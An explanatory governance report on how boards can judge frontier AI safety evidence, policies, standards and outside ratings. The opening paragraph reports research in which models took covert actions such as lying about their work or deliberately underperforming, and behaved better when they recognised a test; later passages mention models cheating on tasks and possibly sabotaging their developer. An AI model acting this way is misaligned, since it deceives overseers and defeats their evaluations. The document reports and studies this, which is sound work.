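Apollo Research and OpenAI had found experimental evidence of the problem in September 2025. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, they trained two OpenAI models not to take covert actions, such as lying about their work or deliberately doing badly on a test. In one of them, o3, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the models' written reasoning often showed that they recognised the tests as tests. The researchers varied this awareness and found that the models took fewer covert actions when they thought they were being evaluated. They could not rule out that this awareness explained part of the improvement.

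This affects tests of behaviour more than tests of ability. If testers suspect that a model is underperforming on purpose, they can assume that it is more capable than its score. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows testers to use a conservative upper bound instead of the measured result, and the company has treated some models as over a threshold because it could not rule out that they were. It is harder to find a conservative assumption about behaviour that would still allow a release. A developer could assume that its model will sabotage its work whenever nobody is watching, but then it would have to rely entirely on monitoring and containment.

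### Faulty test sets

Sometimes the test itself is wrong. SWE-bench Pro is a set of programming tasks taken from real software projects, and automatic checks decide whether each solution works. OpenAI audited it in July 2026 and judged about 30 percent of the tasks to be broken.

Suppose a test has 100 tasks, 30 of them broken, and a model passes 65. If the broken tasks reject every solution, the model has passed 65 of the 70 sound tasks, or 93 percent. If the broken tasks accept anything, it has passed 35 of the 70, or 50 percent. Nobody can tell from the score where in that range the true figure lies. A director would want to know whether anyone had audited the test, but a summary of results may well leave that out.

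When its own measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol failed, METR relied partly on other test scores, which helps only if those tests are sound. Outsiders can inspect the tasks in a public test set. Developers have good reasons to keep their questions about biological weapons secret, but fewer people can then check those questions for mistakes.

### Changing the criteria

Even a perfect measurement needs a threshold to compare it with, and the developer sets that threshold. In version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, Anthropic described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless its safeguards would keep risks below acceptable levels. It dropped this commitment in version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever happens from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it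 cannot commit to following those recommendations unilaterally.

Anthropic's main reason is that the total risk depends on every developer. If one paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace of development, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in his own name in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), writing that some of the old requirements had distorted the company's safety work. He also conceded that Anthropic was responsible for how easily people had got the impression that it had bound itself to pause.

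Some readers thought it was more than an impression. One commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* wrote that Anthropic employees had told him in almost every conversation that the policy was an explicit commitment, and that he should hold the company to it. He made an exception for Karnofsky, who he thought had been consistent. Another passage in the comments disputes that exception, citing Karnofsky's report *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, described its authors' initial reaction as "rather negative", but stressed that Anthropic was not weakening any of its existing safeguards.

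Anthropic may be right that pausing alone would do more harm than good. Its critics would still have a point, because a promise to stop is useful mainly when stopping would hurt the company, and Anthropic withdrew this one before anyone could see whether it would keep it. A director who had relied on the old commitment as the company's outer limit would have needed to work out a new one.

Some commitments to delay remain. If Anthropic has a model that could automate AI research, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all the competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, Anthropic will delay until it matches them. But it admits that it will often lack the information to know whether either situation applies. In April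 2026 Anthropic clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks that's appropriate, but so can any company, and this doesn't tell directors when a pause is due.

Thresholds also change. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its first threshold for AI research, full automation of entry-level work, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, version 3 replaced the old thresholds. By July, the threshold for AI research required either a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or signs that AI was doubling the rate of progress. The July revision also made clear that steady overall progress would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. A separate threshold now covers models that might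 sabotage their developer.

Anthropic gives a reason for each change, and some of the reasons are good. It says the research threshold is meant to capture the start of runaway self-improvement and has been hard to define. Still, a director who learns that a model is under the current threshold needs to ask whether it would have been under last year's.

Anthropic's board must approve changes to the policy after consulting the Trust, so directors can at least reject them. OpenAI's procedure for its *Frontier Governance Framework* sounds weaker. Its legal department manages the updates, and the company presents material ones to the Safety and Security Committee "for oversight", which may or may not include a veto. Unlike FASB, neither company has to publish a draft and take comments first.

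In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the *Preparedness Framework* before any of its models reached a Critical threshold. By August 2026 it was still rewriting the document, and it thought its forthcoming model Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that it had. So OpenAI was revising the rules for its most dangerous class of model when it already had such a model and wanted to release it. Rules written in that position may be sensible, but a board would have more confidence in them if someone else had written them, or if the company had written them earlier.

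### Safeguards that depend on competitors

Some frameworks let a developer's requirements change without a revision to the framework itself. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, if another company releases a model with High or Critical capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's, and share information to support its claim that they are stronger.

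According to the extracts in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Meta sets its thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. A Meta model could therefore fall below those thresholds if a competitor released an equally dangerous model.

These clauses have a sensible basis, because if anyone can already get help with a weapon from one company's model, blocking the same help in another may prevent very little harm. But if several companies reason this way, the total risk can rise well above what their directors would accept. The invented directors from earlier would accept at most a one in 10,000 chance a year of an attack that kills 10,000 people. Suppose a competitor's careless release has already raised the chance to ten in 10,000, and their own company's release would raise it to eleven. The added risk is just within their limit, but the total is eleven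 times that limit, and the next company's directors can make the same argument.

Directors also cannot easily check the facts, because the argument depends on how safe a competitor's model is, and they would normally learn that from their own management. OpenAI's condition that it share supporting information helps, as does Anthropic's requirement that the board and the Trust approve a Risk Report that relies heavily on this kind of reasoning.

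### What expert advice can supply

Boards routinely oversee uncertain technical matters. Few directors of a mining company could check the design of a dam, so they hire engineers. Delaware law, which governs many large American companies, protects directors who rely in good faith on experts chosen with reasonable care. Perhaps an AI company's safety committee needs good advisers more than it needs a standard.

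Good advisers would help. One who knew the field could have told directors that the 11.3 hours depended on a scoring rule, shown them the other two results, and asked to read the attempts in which the model cheated. An adviser could also ask whether anyone had checked the test set for errors, or whether the model's reasoning showed that it recognised the test. Expertise allowed METR's staff to say something useful about GPT-5.6 Sol even after their main measurement had failed.

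An engineer advising on a dam has published design codes and a long record of which dams held and which burst. If two engineers disagree, they can argue about what the code requires or what happened at similar sites. Advisers on AI have much less to appeal to. Christiano thinks the full automation of AI research could easily be anywhere from several months to several years away. He says OpenAI has predicted that it might have the necessary capabilities within 18 months. Another expert might expect it to take decades, and directors have no record of past AI catastrophes against which to check either expert's judgment. When experts disagree this much and there are no criteria for deciding between them, whoever picks the adviser has a large influence on the answer.

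Directors could reduce this problem by having an adviser write down, before the results come in, how the testers will score cheating, what they will do if the model recognises the test, and which results would stop the release. Management could not then choose the most convenient scoring rule after seeing the results. Anthropic once did something similar by having its board approve evaluations in advance. It stopped in October 2024 because its most accurate tests were changing too often for the board to keep up.

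## Do existing AI standards say what is adequate?

Directors who want rules fixed in advance may be able to start from existing texts. Standards bodies, governments and AI developers have published several on managing AI risk, and an accredited firm can certify a company against one of them. Some of these texts require a company to explain in detail why it thinks a model is safe enough, but none sets a maximum level of risk.

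### Procedures and results

A management-system standard covers how an organisation runs its work. It typically requires a written policy, named people in charge, regular internal checks and a way of correcting faults. A performance standard sets a result a product has to reach. Under US federal rules, for example, a new car must stop from 100 kilometres an hour within 70 metres in a standard brake test.

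Many carmakers also follow ISO 9001, the best-known management-system standard, when they design and test their brakes. The federal rule sets the required stopping distance, so ISO 9001 doesn't have to. COSO's loose principles likewise depend on the accounting rules. Frontier AI has management-system standards but no rule that sets a target like the stopping distance, so a company can meet every requirement in those standards while choosing its own target.

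### What an ISO 42001 certificate covers

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It is a management-system standard for any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI, so it applies equally to a frontier developer and to a bank with a chatbot. A company must assess the risks of its AI systems and their possible effects on people and society, decide what to do about them, audit its own work, and have senior managers review the results. An annex lists 38 controls, and the company must give reasons for any it leaves out. The company must also have criteria for telling acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, but it chooses them itself.

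To be certified, a company hires a certification body, whose auditors read its documents, interview staff and check samples of its records. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit at least once a year. A separate accreditation body supervises the certification body. In July 2025, ISO published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets extra requirements for bodies that certify companies against ISO 42001 (ISO, 2025). According to BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), the British edition, these include specific competence criteria for the certification bodies' staff because the market is new.

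ISO 42001 comes with written criteria, an outside examiner who sees internal records, and a body that supervises the examiner. Few other checks on AI companies have all three. But a safety committee can't use it to decide whether to release a model, because the criteria don't cover that decision.

Anthropic (2025) announced its certificate on 13 January 2025, six months before ISO/IEC 42006 came out. Schellman, a certifier accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board, issued it. Anthropic called the certificate "independent validation that we have implemented a comprehensive framework" for identifying, assessing and mitigating risks, which is fair as long as "comprehensive" isn't taken to mean that the framework is effective.

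Neither the announcement nor the Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) states which products or teams the certificate covers. A certificate's scope can be narrow. ServiceNow, a business software company, limits its certificate to the management system behind its ServiceNow AI products, and AWS, Amazon's cloud business, limits its own to the services listed on it. A director at a frontier developer should read the scope statement on the certificate itself, mainly to check whether it covers the teams that train and test new models or only the products that customers buy. Anthropic provides its certificate through its Trust Center.

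Even with the widest scope, the auditor does not repeat the company's evaluations. The invented developer that asked its model each biological question only once would probably do well in the audit, since it had a written procedure, a deadline, complete records and a named person who signed. ISO 42001 does not specify how many attempts testers must give a model or how they should treat refusals. A good auditor might ask how the company checks its test methods, but the company could describe a procedure and pass without anyone discovering that the model could score 74.

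Three months before it announced its ISO 42001 certificate, Anthropic published a list of tests it had done late and elicitation techniques its tests had lacked. A management-system auditor could count that list in Anthropic's favour, because the company had found the faults, recorded them and changed its procedures. A safety committee would also want to know whether the weaker tests had missed a dangerous ability. ISO 42001 would not have prevented Anthropic from dropping its public commitment on catastrophic risk in February 2026, because a certified company may revise its own risk criteria.

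### Advice without a pass mark

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its *AI Risk Management Framework* in January 2023. It divides risk management into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and describes the outcomes a company should aim for under each. Companies use it voluntarily and NIST does not certify them, so when a company claims to follow the framework, often only the company itself has checked.

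NIST recommends that companies document their risk tolerance, but expressly does not prescribe one. It also recommends that companies safely stop development and deployment if catastrophic risks are present. But it gives no test for when such a risk is present, so a company that trusts its safeguards can always conclude that it isn't.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. Its *Publications* page lists five technical reports from April 2025 to February 2026, on capability assessments, thresholds, mitigations, third-party assessments and cyber risks, as well as shorter briefs up to July 2026. Unlike ISO 42001, these deal specifically with frontier models, so an engineer may find them more useful. But they are advice from the companies' own association, and nobody certifies that a member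 follows it. A board should worry if its company lags behind practices that its own industry recommends, but keeping up with them does little to show that the company's risk processes are adequate.

### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on companies with the most capable general-purpose models. The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one voluntary way to meet them. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole Code, xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta refused to sign. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

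Before release, a signatory must identify the ways its model could cause large-scale harm, analyse each one, and decide whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the company adds safeguards and repeats the steps, and it may proceed only once it finds the risk acceptable. It makes this decision using risk tiers, which work much like capability thresholds. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be beyond what the model has reached. The company must also leave a safety margin, for instance in case its tests didn't bring out the model's full ability or someone gets round a safeguard.

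The company then sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models. The report must justify the decision and describe the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. It must also include all relevant evaluation results, explain how staff scored them and elicited the model's abilities, and provide at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation.

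This would have helped in the biological case. If a quarter of the model's 200 answers were refusals, five random samples would include at least one refusal about three times in four, and an official could see that the testers had marked it wrong. A Model Report that relied on METR's measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol would likewise have to explain how METR scored the cheating. The report goes to the AI Office rather than the board, but directors can ask for a copy and should learn much more from it than from a summary.

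According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, the Code also requires signatories to assign responsibility for overseeing systemic risk and for assurance. At least once a year after a model goes on the market, the company must assess whether its framework is appropriate for the risks and whether it has followed the framework. Adequacy and compliance reviews cover the same two questions, but under the Code the company can assess both itself.

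The company must estimate the probability and severity of each harm, but the Code lets it do so in words such as "moderate" and "unlikely". In the invented case, the developer could describe a one in 1,000 yearly chance of 10,000 deaths as "unlikely" with a "high" impact, and its directors would not know that the risk was ten times what they would accept. The AI Office can challenge the company's conclusion, but the Code contains no figure for the Office to cite.

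METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template that draws mainly on the Code, shows how much a company decides for itself. A model reaches the template's tier for cyberattacks when it succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. METR notes that the Code does not prescribe this tier, so another company might choose forty hours. METR does not believe that its template reduces risks to acceptable levels. This suggests that a company could follow the Code and still be unsafe, but doesn't prove it, because the Code requires a state-of-the-art framework and METR doubts that its template qualifies.

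No one certifies that a company follows the Code. The AI Office, which gained enforcement powers in August 2026, can assess whether a signatory complies with the AI Act, but under the Code's terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

### Harmonised standards

CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, are writing technical standards for the AI Act at the Commission's request. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first of these in July. EN 18286 is a standard for quality management systems, so it too mainly covers how a company organises its work. On 14 October the Commission published a decision recognising it, according to Digital Policy Alert.

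This recognition has legal force. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that authorities must presume that a system following a recognised standard meets the matching legal requirements, and must prove otherwise if they disagree. The Commission did not simply adopt ISO 42001, because that standard's goals and definitions do not match the quality management system the Act requires.

The standards cover high-risk AI systems, such as software for hiring or law enforcement, not the catastrophic risks of general-purpose models. They also seem unlikely to set a risk limit. CEN-CENELEC's draft standard, *AI Risk Management* (2026), requires providers to have objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". The draft was out for comment in mid-2026.

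The work is also late. Under CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a draft can skip the final vote if the comment stage goes well, with the comments left for the next version. The law firm CMS reports that several members of the drafting committee warned that speeding up could undermine consensus. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, citing the delayed standards as one reason.

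Developers will probably wait longer for standards on general-purpose models. The Commission wants to try out the Code first, which could leave companies without legal certainty until at least 2030, according to Bertuzzi (2025, *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*).

### Could an examiner use these texts?

Under ISAE 3000, an examiner must check that criteria are suitable before giving assurance. The table applies the standard's five tests of suitability to ISO 42001 and the Code, assuming the reader is a safety committee deciding whether a risk process is good enough for a model's release.

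| Test | ISO/IEC 42001 | EU Code, Safety and Security chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Fails for this decision. It concerns how the company manages AI, not whether a model is safe to release | Passes. It requires a justified decision about each model's risk |
| Completeness | Fails. It has no requirements on dangerous capabilities or on how hard testers should try | Mostly passes. It covers testing, safeguards, security and monitoring, but sets no limit on risk |
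| Reliability | Mostly passes. Two auditors can usually agree on whether an internal audit took place | Mostly fails. Two examiners could disagree about what is "appropriate" or "state of the art" |
| Neutrality | Mixed. An international committee wrote it, but the company picks the scope and the risk criteria | Mixed. Independent experts led the drafting, but the company sets the tiers and judges its own risk |
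| Understandability | Passes, though a reader can easily take a certificate to mean too much | Passes for specialists. Most directors would need help with a Model Report |

Examiners are more likely to agree on whether a company meets ISO 42001 than on whether it meets the Code, partly because ISO 42001 demands less. The Code covers the judgements that matter most for a release, and competent people disagree about those. According to METR, the Code defines "state of the art" as going beyond best practice. One examiner could conclude that no company meets this definition, and another that the leading company meets it automatically.

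Some of the Code's requirements are specific enough for any examiner to check, such as whether a Model Report has five random samples per evaluation and whether the company sent its framework to the AI Office within five business days. An accountant could give assurance on a list of such items, but that would only be a compliance review.

### Why nobody has agreed on a number

Regulators in some other fields do set numerical limits. In civil aviation, the designer of a large aircraft has to show that each possible catastrophic system failure has a chance of about one in a billion or less per flight hour. Regulators derived this limit from accident records. Older aircraft had roughly one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of them, or one per ten million hours. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, and they assumed that an aircraft had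 about 100 possible catastrophic system failures, so they set the limit for each at one in a billion.

Engineers can't fly a plane for a billion hours to check a failure rate of one in a billion per hour, so they calculate it from the failure rates of the parts. If an aircraft loses a function only when three independent units fail in the same hour, and each unit fails once in 1,000 hours, the chance of losing that function in any given hour is one in a billion. An AI developer might have three safeguards that each stop 90 percent of dangerous requests. If the safeguards were independent, only one dangerous request in 1,000 would get through. But wording that gets past one safeguard may well get past the others, and an attacker can keep trying.

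AI also has no comparable accident record. The hypothetical directors would need about 30,000 years without an attack to show from experience alone, with 95 percent confidence, that the risk was within their limit of one in 10,000 a year. Three years without an attack would only rule out a yearly chance above 63 percent. Both figures assume a constant yearly chance, which won't hold if the models keep changing. Records of smaller incidents could help, but a standard for what they should contain, ISO/IEC 25870, was still in development in July 2026. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet, gives that status.

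Developers also disagree about which dangers to count. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* shows that in December 2025, Meta's framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, while Google DeepMind's also covered large-scale manipulation and models that work against their developers. Developers also measure added risk against different baselines. OpenAI compared a model's help with biological weapons to the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compared it to a world without generative AI. Two companies could therefore report different added risks for the same model even if they agreed on every test result.

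Microsoft prefers qualitative thresholds because they offer flexibility while understanding of frontier AI risk is still developing. xAI is one of the few companies to rely heavily on numbers. Its August 2025 framework required that a model answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions before release. This threshold measures how often the model refuses, and nobody can use it to estimate the chance of an attack without knowing who is asking, how often they try and what they could do with the answers.

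These problems make a limit hard to check, but people can still choose one. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided that a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1 percent to its neighbours' risk of dying in an accident. This was a public body's judgement about how much danger the public should bear. The Commission also aims for less than one case of severe core damage per 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. Worldwide, at least five power reactors have suffered such damage in around 20,000 reactor-years, or about one per 4,000 reactor-years. The American goal does not bind other countries, but the comparison shows that setting a limit doesn't guarantee that an industry will meet it.

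No public body has made a similar decision for frontier AI. A developer has little reason to volunteer a strict limit, because it might not be able to show that it had met the limit.

### Principles or precise rules

Regulators have good reason to leave the texts flexible. If the invented 200 questions and 60 percent limit were written into law, every developer would have an incentive to pass that test but little to improve it. A requirement to use state-of-the-art methods gets stricter as methods improve, without anyone rewriting it. The Code's recitals cite the pace of AI development as a reason to interpret the Code by its purpose, and call for precaution where the data don't allow a complete assessment.

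The experts who led the drafting did not expect principles alone to be enough. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they recommended regular updates, for example every two years, and continuing guidance from the AI Office. But in February 2026 the Commission put codes of practice among its lower priorities for that year's secondary legislation, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

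Flexible wording also favors whoever interprets it first, usually the company. LexisNexis reports that the third draft of the Code removed key performance indicators and gave developers more room in how they achieve its aims. A developer can argue that almost any choice was "appropriate", and an examiner who disagrees can offer only a professional opinion in response. Flexibility can therefore make the text more useful to engineers while making it harder for an examiner to reach an independent conclusion.

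Rules can be precise without setting an acceptable level of risk. A rule on how hard testers must try would go out of date more slowly than a pass mark. A board can also specify some of what the Code leaves open. Before the tests, it could define "unlikely" as less than one in 10,000 a year and require management to give every estimate as a range of probabilities. The limit would still be the company's own, but an outside reviewer would have a definite figure to check against.

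## How are developers' safety frameworks rated from outside?

Several groups have graded developers' safety frameworks, although no standards body has set a pass mark. Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve companies for SaferAI, a French non-profit, in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025, revised March 2026). In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a panel of experts graded nine companies on their frameworks, among other things. The highest marks were 34 percent from SaferAI and a C+ from the panel. What these low marks mean depends on what the raters were comparing the companies with.

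### How SaferAI scores a framework

SaferAI published its first ratings in October 2024. Its founder, Siméon Campos, told TIME that the ratings would fill a gap as long as governments did no assessments of their own. At first SaferAI rated each company on everything it had made public. It now scores only the framework, because a framework is a formal commitment, while a system card or a research paper may describe something the company did once. This also stops big companies from gaining points just by publishing more.

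The twelve companies promised at a summit in Seoul in 2024 to publish frameworks, and then did so. They are Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, plus Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Microsoft, Naver and NVIDIA. Stelling and colleagues scored each framework on 65 criteria, which makes 780 scores in all. The criteria fall into four dimensions:

- **Risk identification** covers how the company lists known dangers, looks for unknown ones, and works out how each could lead to harm.
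- **Risk analysis and evaluation** covers its risk tolerance and the measurable thresholds that follow from it.
- **Risk treatment** covers security, safeguards against misuse, protection against loss of control, and checks that all of these work.
- **Risk governance** covers who decides, who can challenge the decision, and who audits the process.

Each dimension counts for a quarter of the total. Within each dimension, the researchers give more weight to the criteria they think are more important.

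A criterion can score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 percent. Zero means the company doesn't mention the matter, 50 means a structured approach with important gaps, and 100 means the highest possible standard. The steps are smaller at the ends of the scale, partly so the researchers can distinguish silence from a passing mention. One researcher scored the first three dimensions, another scored governance, and two more checked all the scores for consistency. The researchers published more than 100,000 words in total, giving the passage behind each score, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

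One criterion is whether the company describes, at least in words, the greatest risk it will accept. Meta got 75 percent because it lists the catastrophic outcomes it means to prevent for each kind of danger. xAI got 50 percent because it gave figures for misuse (more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion of damage) but no tolerance for losing control of its models. Google DeepMind got 10 percent because it referred to "severe harm" without defining it.

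Another SaferAI criterion requires a risk tolerance that combines severity with probability, and no company scored above 10 percent on it. The limit set by the hypothetical directors on the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack is an example of such a tolerance.

Stelling and colleagues also give companies less credit for saying they "may" do something than for saying they "will". Google DeepMind wrote that it would update its safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system's risk is acceptable, by attacking its own systems and revising its threat models. In the next version of its framework, it wrote that the safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary". xAI likewise replaced a promise to notify law enforcement immediately with a statement that it may do so. Both companies lost points for changes like these. The researchers acknowledge that the companies may not have changed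 what they do, but outsiders can't hold a company to something it only said it might do.

Companies have a legal reason to prefer the vaguer wording. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, so a precise promise that earns points from SaferAI also gives the state something to enforce. Stelling and colleagues accept that their method encourages companies to take on more legal exposure, because they think frameworks exist to make companies accountable.

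The method can catch some gaps that a management-system audit would probably miss. One criterion is whether the company explains how its testers will bring out a model's full ability, as a real attacker would. OpenAI scored 90 percent on this and five companies scored zero. The invented developer from the biological case would also do badly, but a zero on one of 65 criteria would barely change its overall score. A rater would also never see the flawed test.

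### The scores

The table gives SaferAI's results for the five leading developers. The peer ceiling is the score a company would get if it copied the best practice among the twelve companies on each criterion.

| Company | Overall | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
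| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 11% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Peer ceiling | 51% | 47% | 28% | 54% | 75% |

Each overall score is the unweighted average of the scores on the four dimensions. Anthropic's is (26 + 21 + 41 + 49) ÷ 4 = 34.25, or 34 percent after rounding. OpenAI's is 33.25 percent.

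Anthropic's one-point lead comes from governance, where it is 14 points ahead. OpenAI would rank first if governance counted for less than about 19 percent of the total, instead of 25, and the other dimensions shared the rest equally. Any total score requires weights, and equal ones are a natural choice, but a director shouldn't rely much on which company ranked first.

G42, a technology company from the United Arab Emirates, came third with 24 percent. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework. Cohere came last with 8 percent, and eight of the twelve companies scored 20 percent or less.

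The peer ceiling can be well above any real company's score. Suppose there were only two criteria, and one company scored 90 and 10 while another scored 10 and 90. Each would average 50, but a company that copied the better practice on each criterion would score 90. Stelling and colleagues use the actual ceiling of 51 percent to argue that much better frameworks are already possible without new research, because some company has already written each part.

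On 24 of the 65 criteria, the highest score belongs to a company outside the leading five. NVIDIA, for example, commits to regular safety drills, and a director at another company could reasonably ask management why it doesn't do the same. But the researchers also suggest that companies without the most dangerous models may find it easier to make ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out.

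The 28 percent ceiling for risk analysis looks too low. A ceiling made from the best mark on every criterion should be higher than OpenAI's own score, which is also 28 percent, because OpenAI was outscored by Meta on defining a risk tolerance and by Google DeepMind on justifying its pairs of thresholds and safeguards. The overall figure is therefore probably somewhat higher than 51 percent, which would strengthen the researchers' argument.

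Even so, companies have the least to copy from each other in risk analysis. In governance, the ceiling is 75 percent but the median is only 20 percent. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could borrow good governance practices from banking, aviation and nuclear power but mostly haven't. They also suggest that nobody may yet have worked out how to set and measure a tolerance for AI risk. A board that wants quick improvements should probably start with governance.

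Anthropic's 34 percent is for version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025. Version 3 came out in February 2026, after the researchers had finished their assessment. It could score higher or lower, because Anthropic dropped some of its commitments to halt development, which had earned 50 percent, but introduced outside reviews of its Risk Reports. SaferAI last updated its online ratings in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, so it is worth checking them for a current framework's score before quoting the paper.

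### Audits, risk officers and boards

Some of SaferAI's governance criteria cover roles that an audit committee would take for granted, such as internal auditors, who check the company's work but don't report to the managers who do it. Seven of the twelve companies, including OpenAI and Meta, scored zero on involving internal auditors in AI risk. Microsoft scored highest, at 50 percent. It wrote that its framework was subject to independent internal audit, but didn't say whether the auditors would examine the risks themselves or only check that staff had followed the procedure.

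Nine companies scored zero on whether they have a senior executive in charge of AI risk. Anthropic scored 75 percent for its Responsible Scaling Officer, but Stelling and colleagues couldn't tell whether the officer is meant to make decisions or challenge them. Banks usually separate those jobs, since someone who has approved a release is not well placed to criticise it.

OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company, scored 90 percent on oversight by a board committee, while nine companies scored 10 percent or less. OpenAI earned its score for the powers its framework gives the Safety and Security Committee, so it would have scored the same if the committee never used them. Anthropic scored 25 percent because its policy involves the board but names no risk committee. On a separate criterion, it scored 75 percent for its Long-Term Benefit Trust, and no other company came close to that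 score.

Companies did better at describing how they decide whether to go ahead with a model, with nine of the twelve scoring at least 50 percent. They did much worse on whether anyone can challenge management. OpenAI got 90 percent for having an advisory committee, its internal Safety Advisory Group, but only 50 percent on challenges to management, because its leaders can make decisions without the group.

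G42 scored 90 percent for promising annual outside audits. But all twelve developers scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators write up their findings without interference or suppression, so a director who receives an outsider's report should ask whether management could edit it.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute publishes its index about twice a year. The fourth edition, from July 2026, covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains:

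- risk assessment
- current harms
- safety frameworks
- existential safety, meaning plans for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities
- governance and accountability
- information sharing

The institute's staff collected evidence until 3 June 2026, mostly from public documents, news reports and published tests. They also sent the companies a 35-question survey on matters such as whistleblowing, outside testing and internal use of new models. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered it, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

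OpenAI disclosed in the survey that outside testing had finished only after a period of broad use inside the company. A safety committee would want to know this, because a model that could sabotage its developer might do so before the testing was finished. No other company disclosed how its outside tests related to internal use, so OpenAI may look worse here only because it answered.

Seven reviewers then graded the companies, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger, the governance researcher Robert Trager, and Sneha Revanur, who founded a youth organisation that campaigns for AI regulation. Each reviewer graded the domains closest to their expertise, giving each company one letter per domain. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averaged them to get each company's score in each domain. The overall score is the average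 of the six domain scores. The institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential.

SaferAI fixes the weight of every criterion in advance, but the index does not fix weights within a domain. Suppose three reviewers agree that a company deserves a B for identifying risks, a D for analysing them, a C for treating them and an A for governance. The first weights all four equally and gets 2.5, a C+. The second gives risk analysis as much weight as the other three combined and gets 2.0, a C. The third does the same for governance and gets 3.0, a B. Their average is 2.5, so a reader of the index would see a C+ but not the reviewers' disagreement about what matters.

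There is a good case for this freedom, because an expert who finds one fatal flaw can mark the company down heavily, whereas under fixed weights the flaw might lower the grade by only a point or two. But an outsider cannot recompute the grade, and a company that wants to improve it has to guess what mattered to the reviewers beyond what they explained in their comments.

| Company | Overall grade | Overall score | Safety frameworks grade |
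|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

Small differences in score can change a company's letter grade. OpenAI fell just short of the 2.3 needed for a C+, although the text of the institute's report gives it a C+ in one place. xAI got an F because it missed a D- by 0.05.

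A safety committee should look at the domain grades before the overall grade. The overall grade also covers watermarking, user privacy and military work, which matter to the public but are weak evidence of whether the company's tests would catch a dangerous model. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the scores do not certify how safely any particular model performs.

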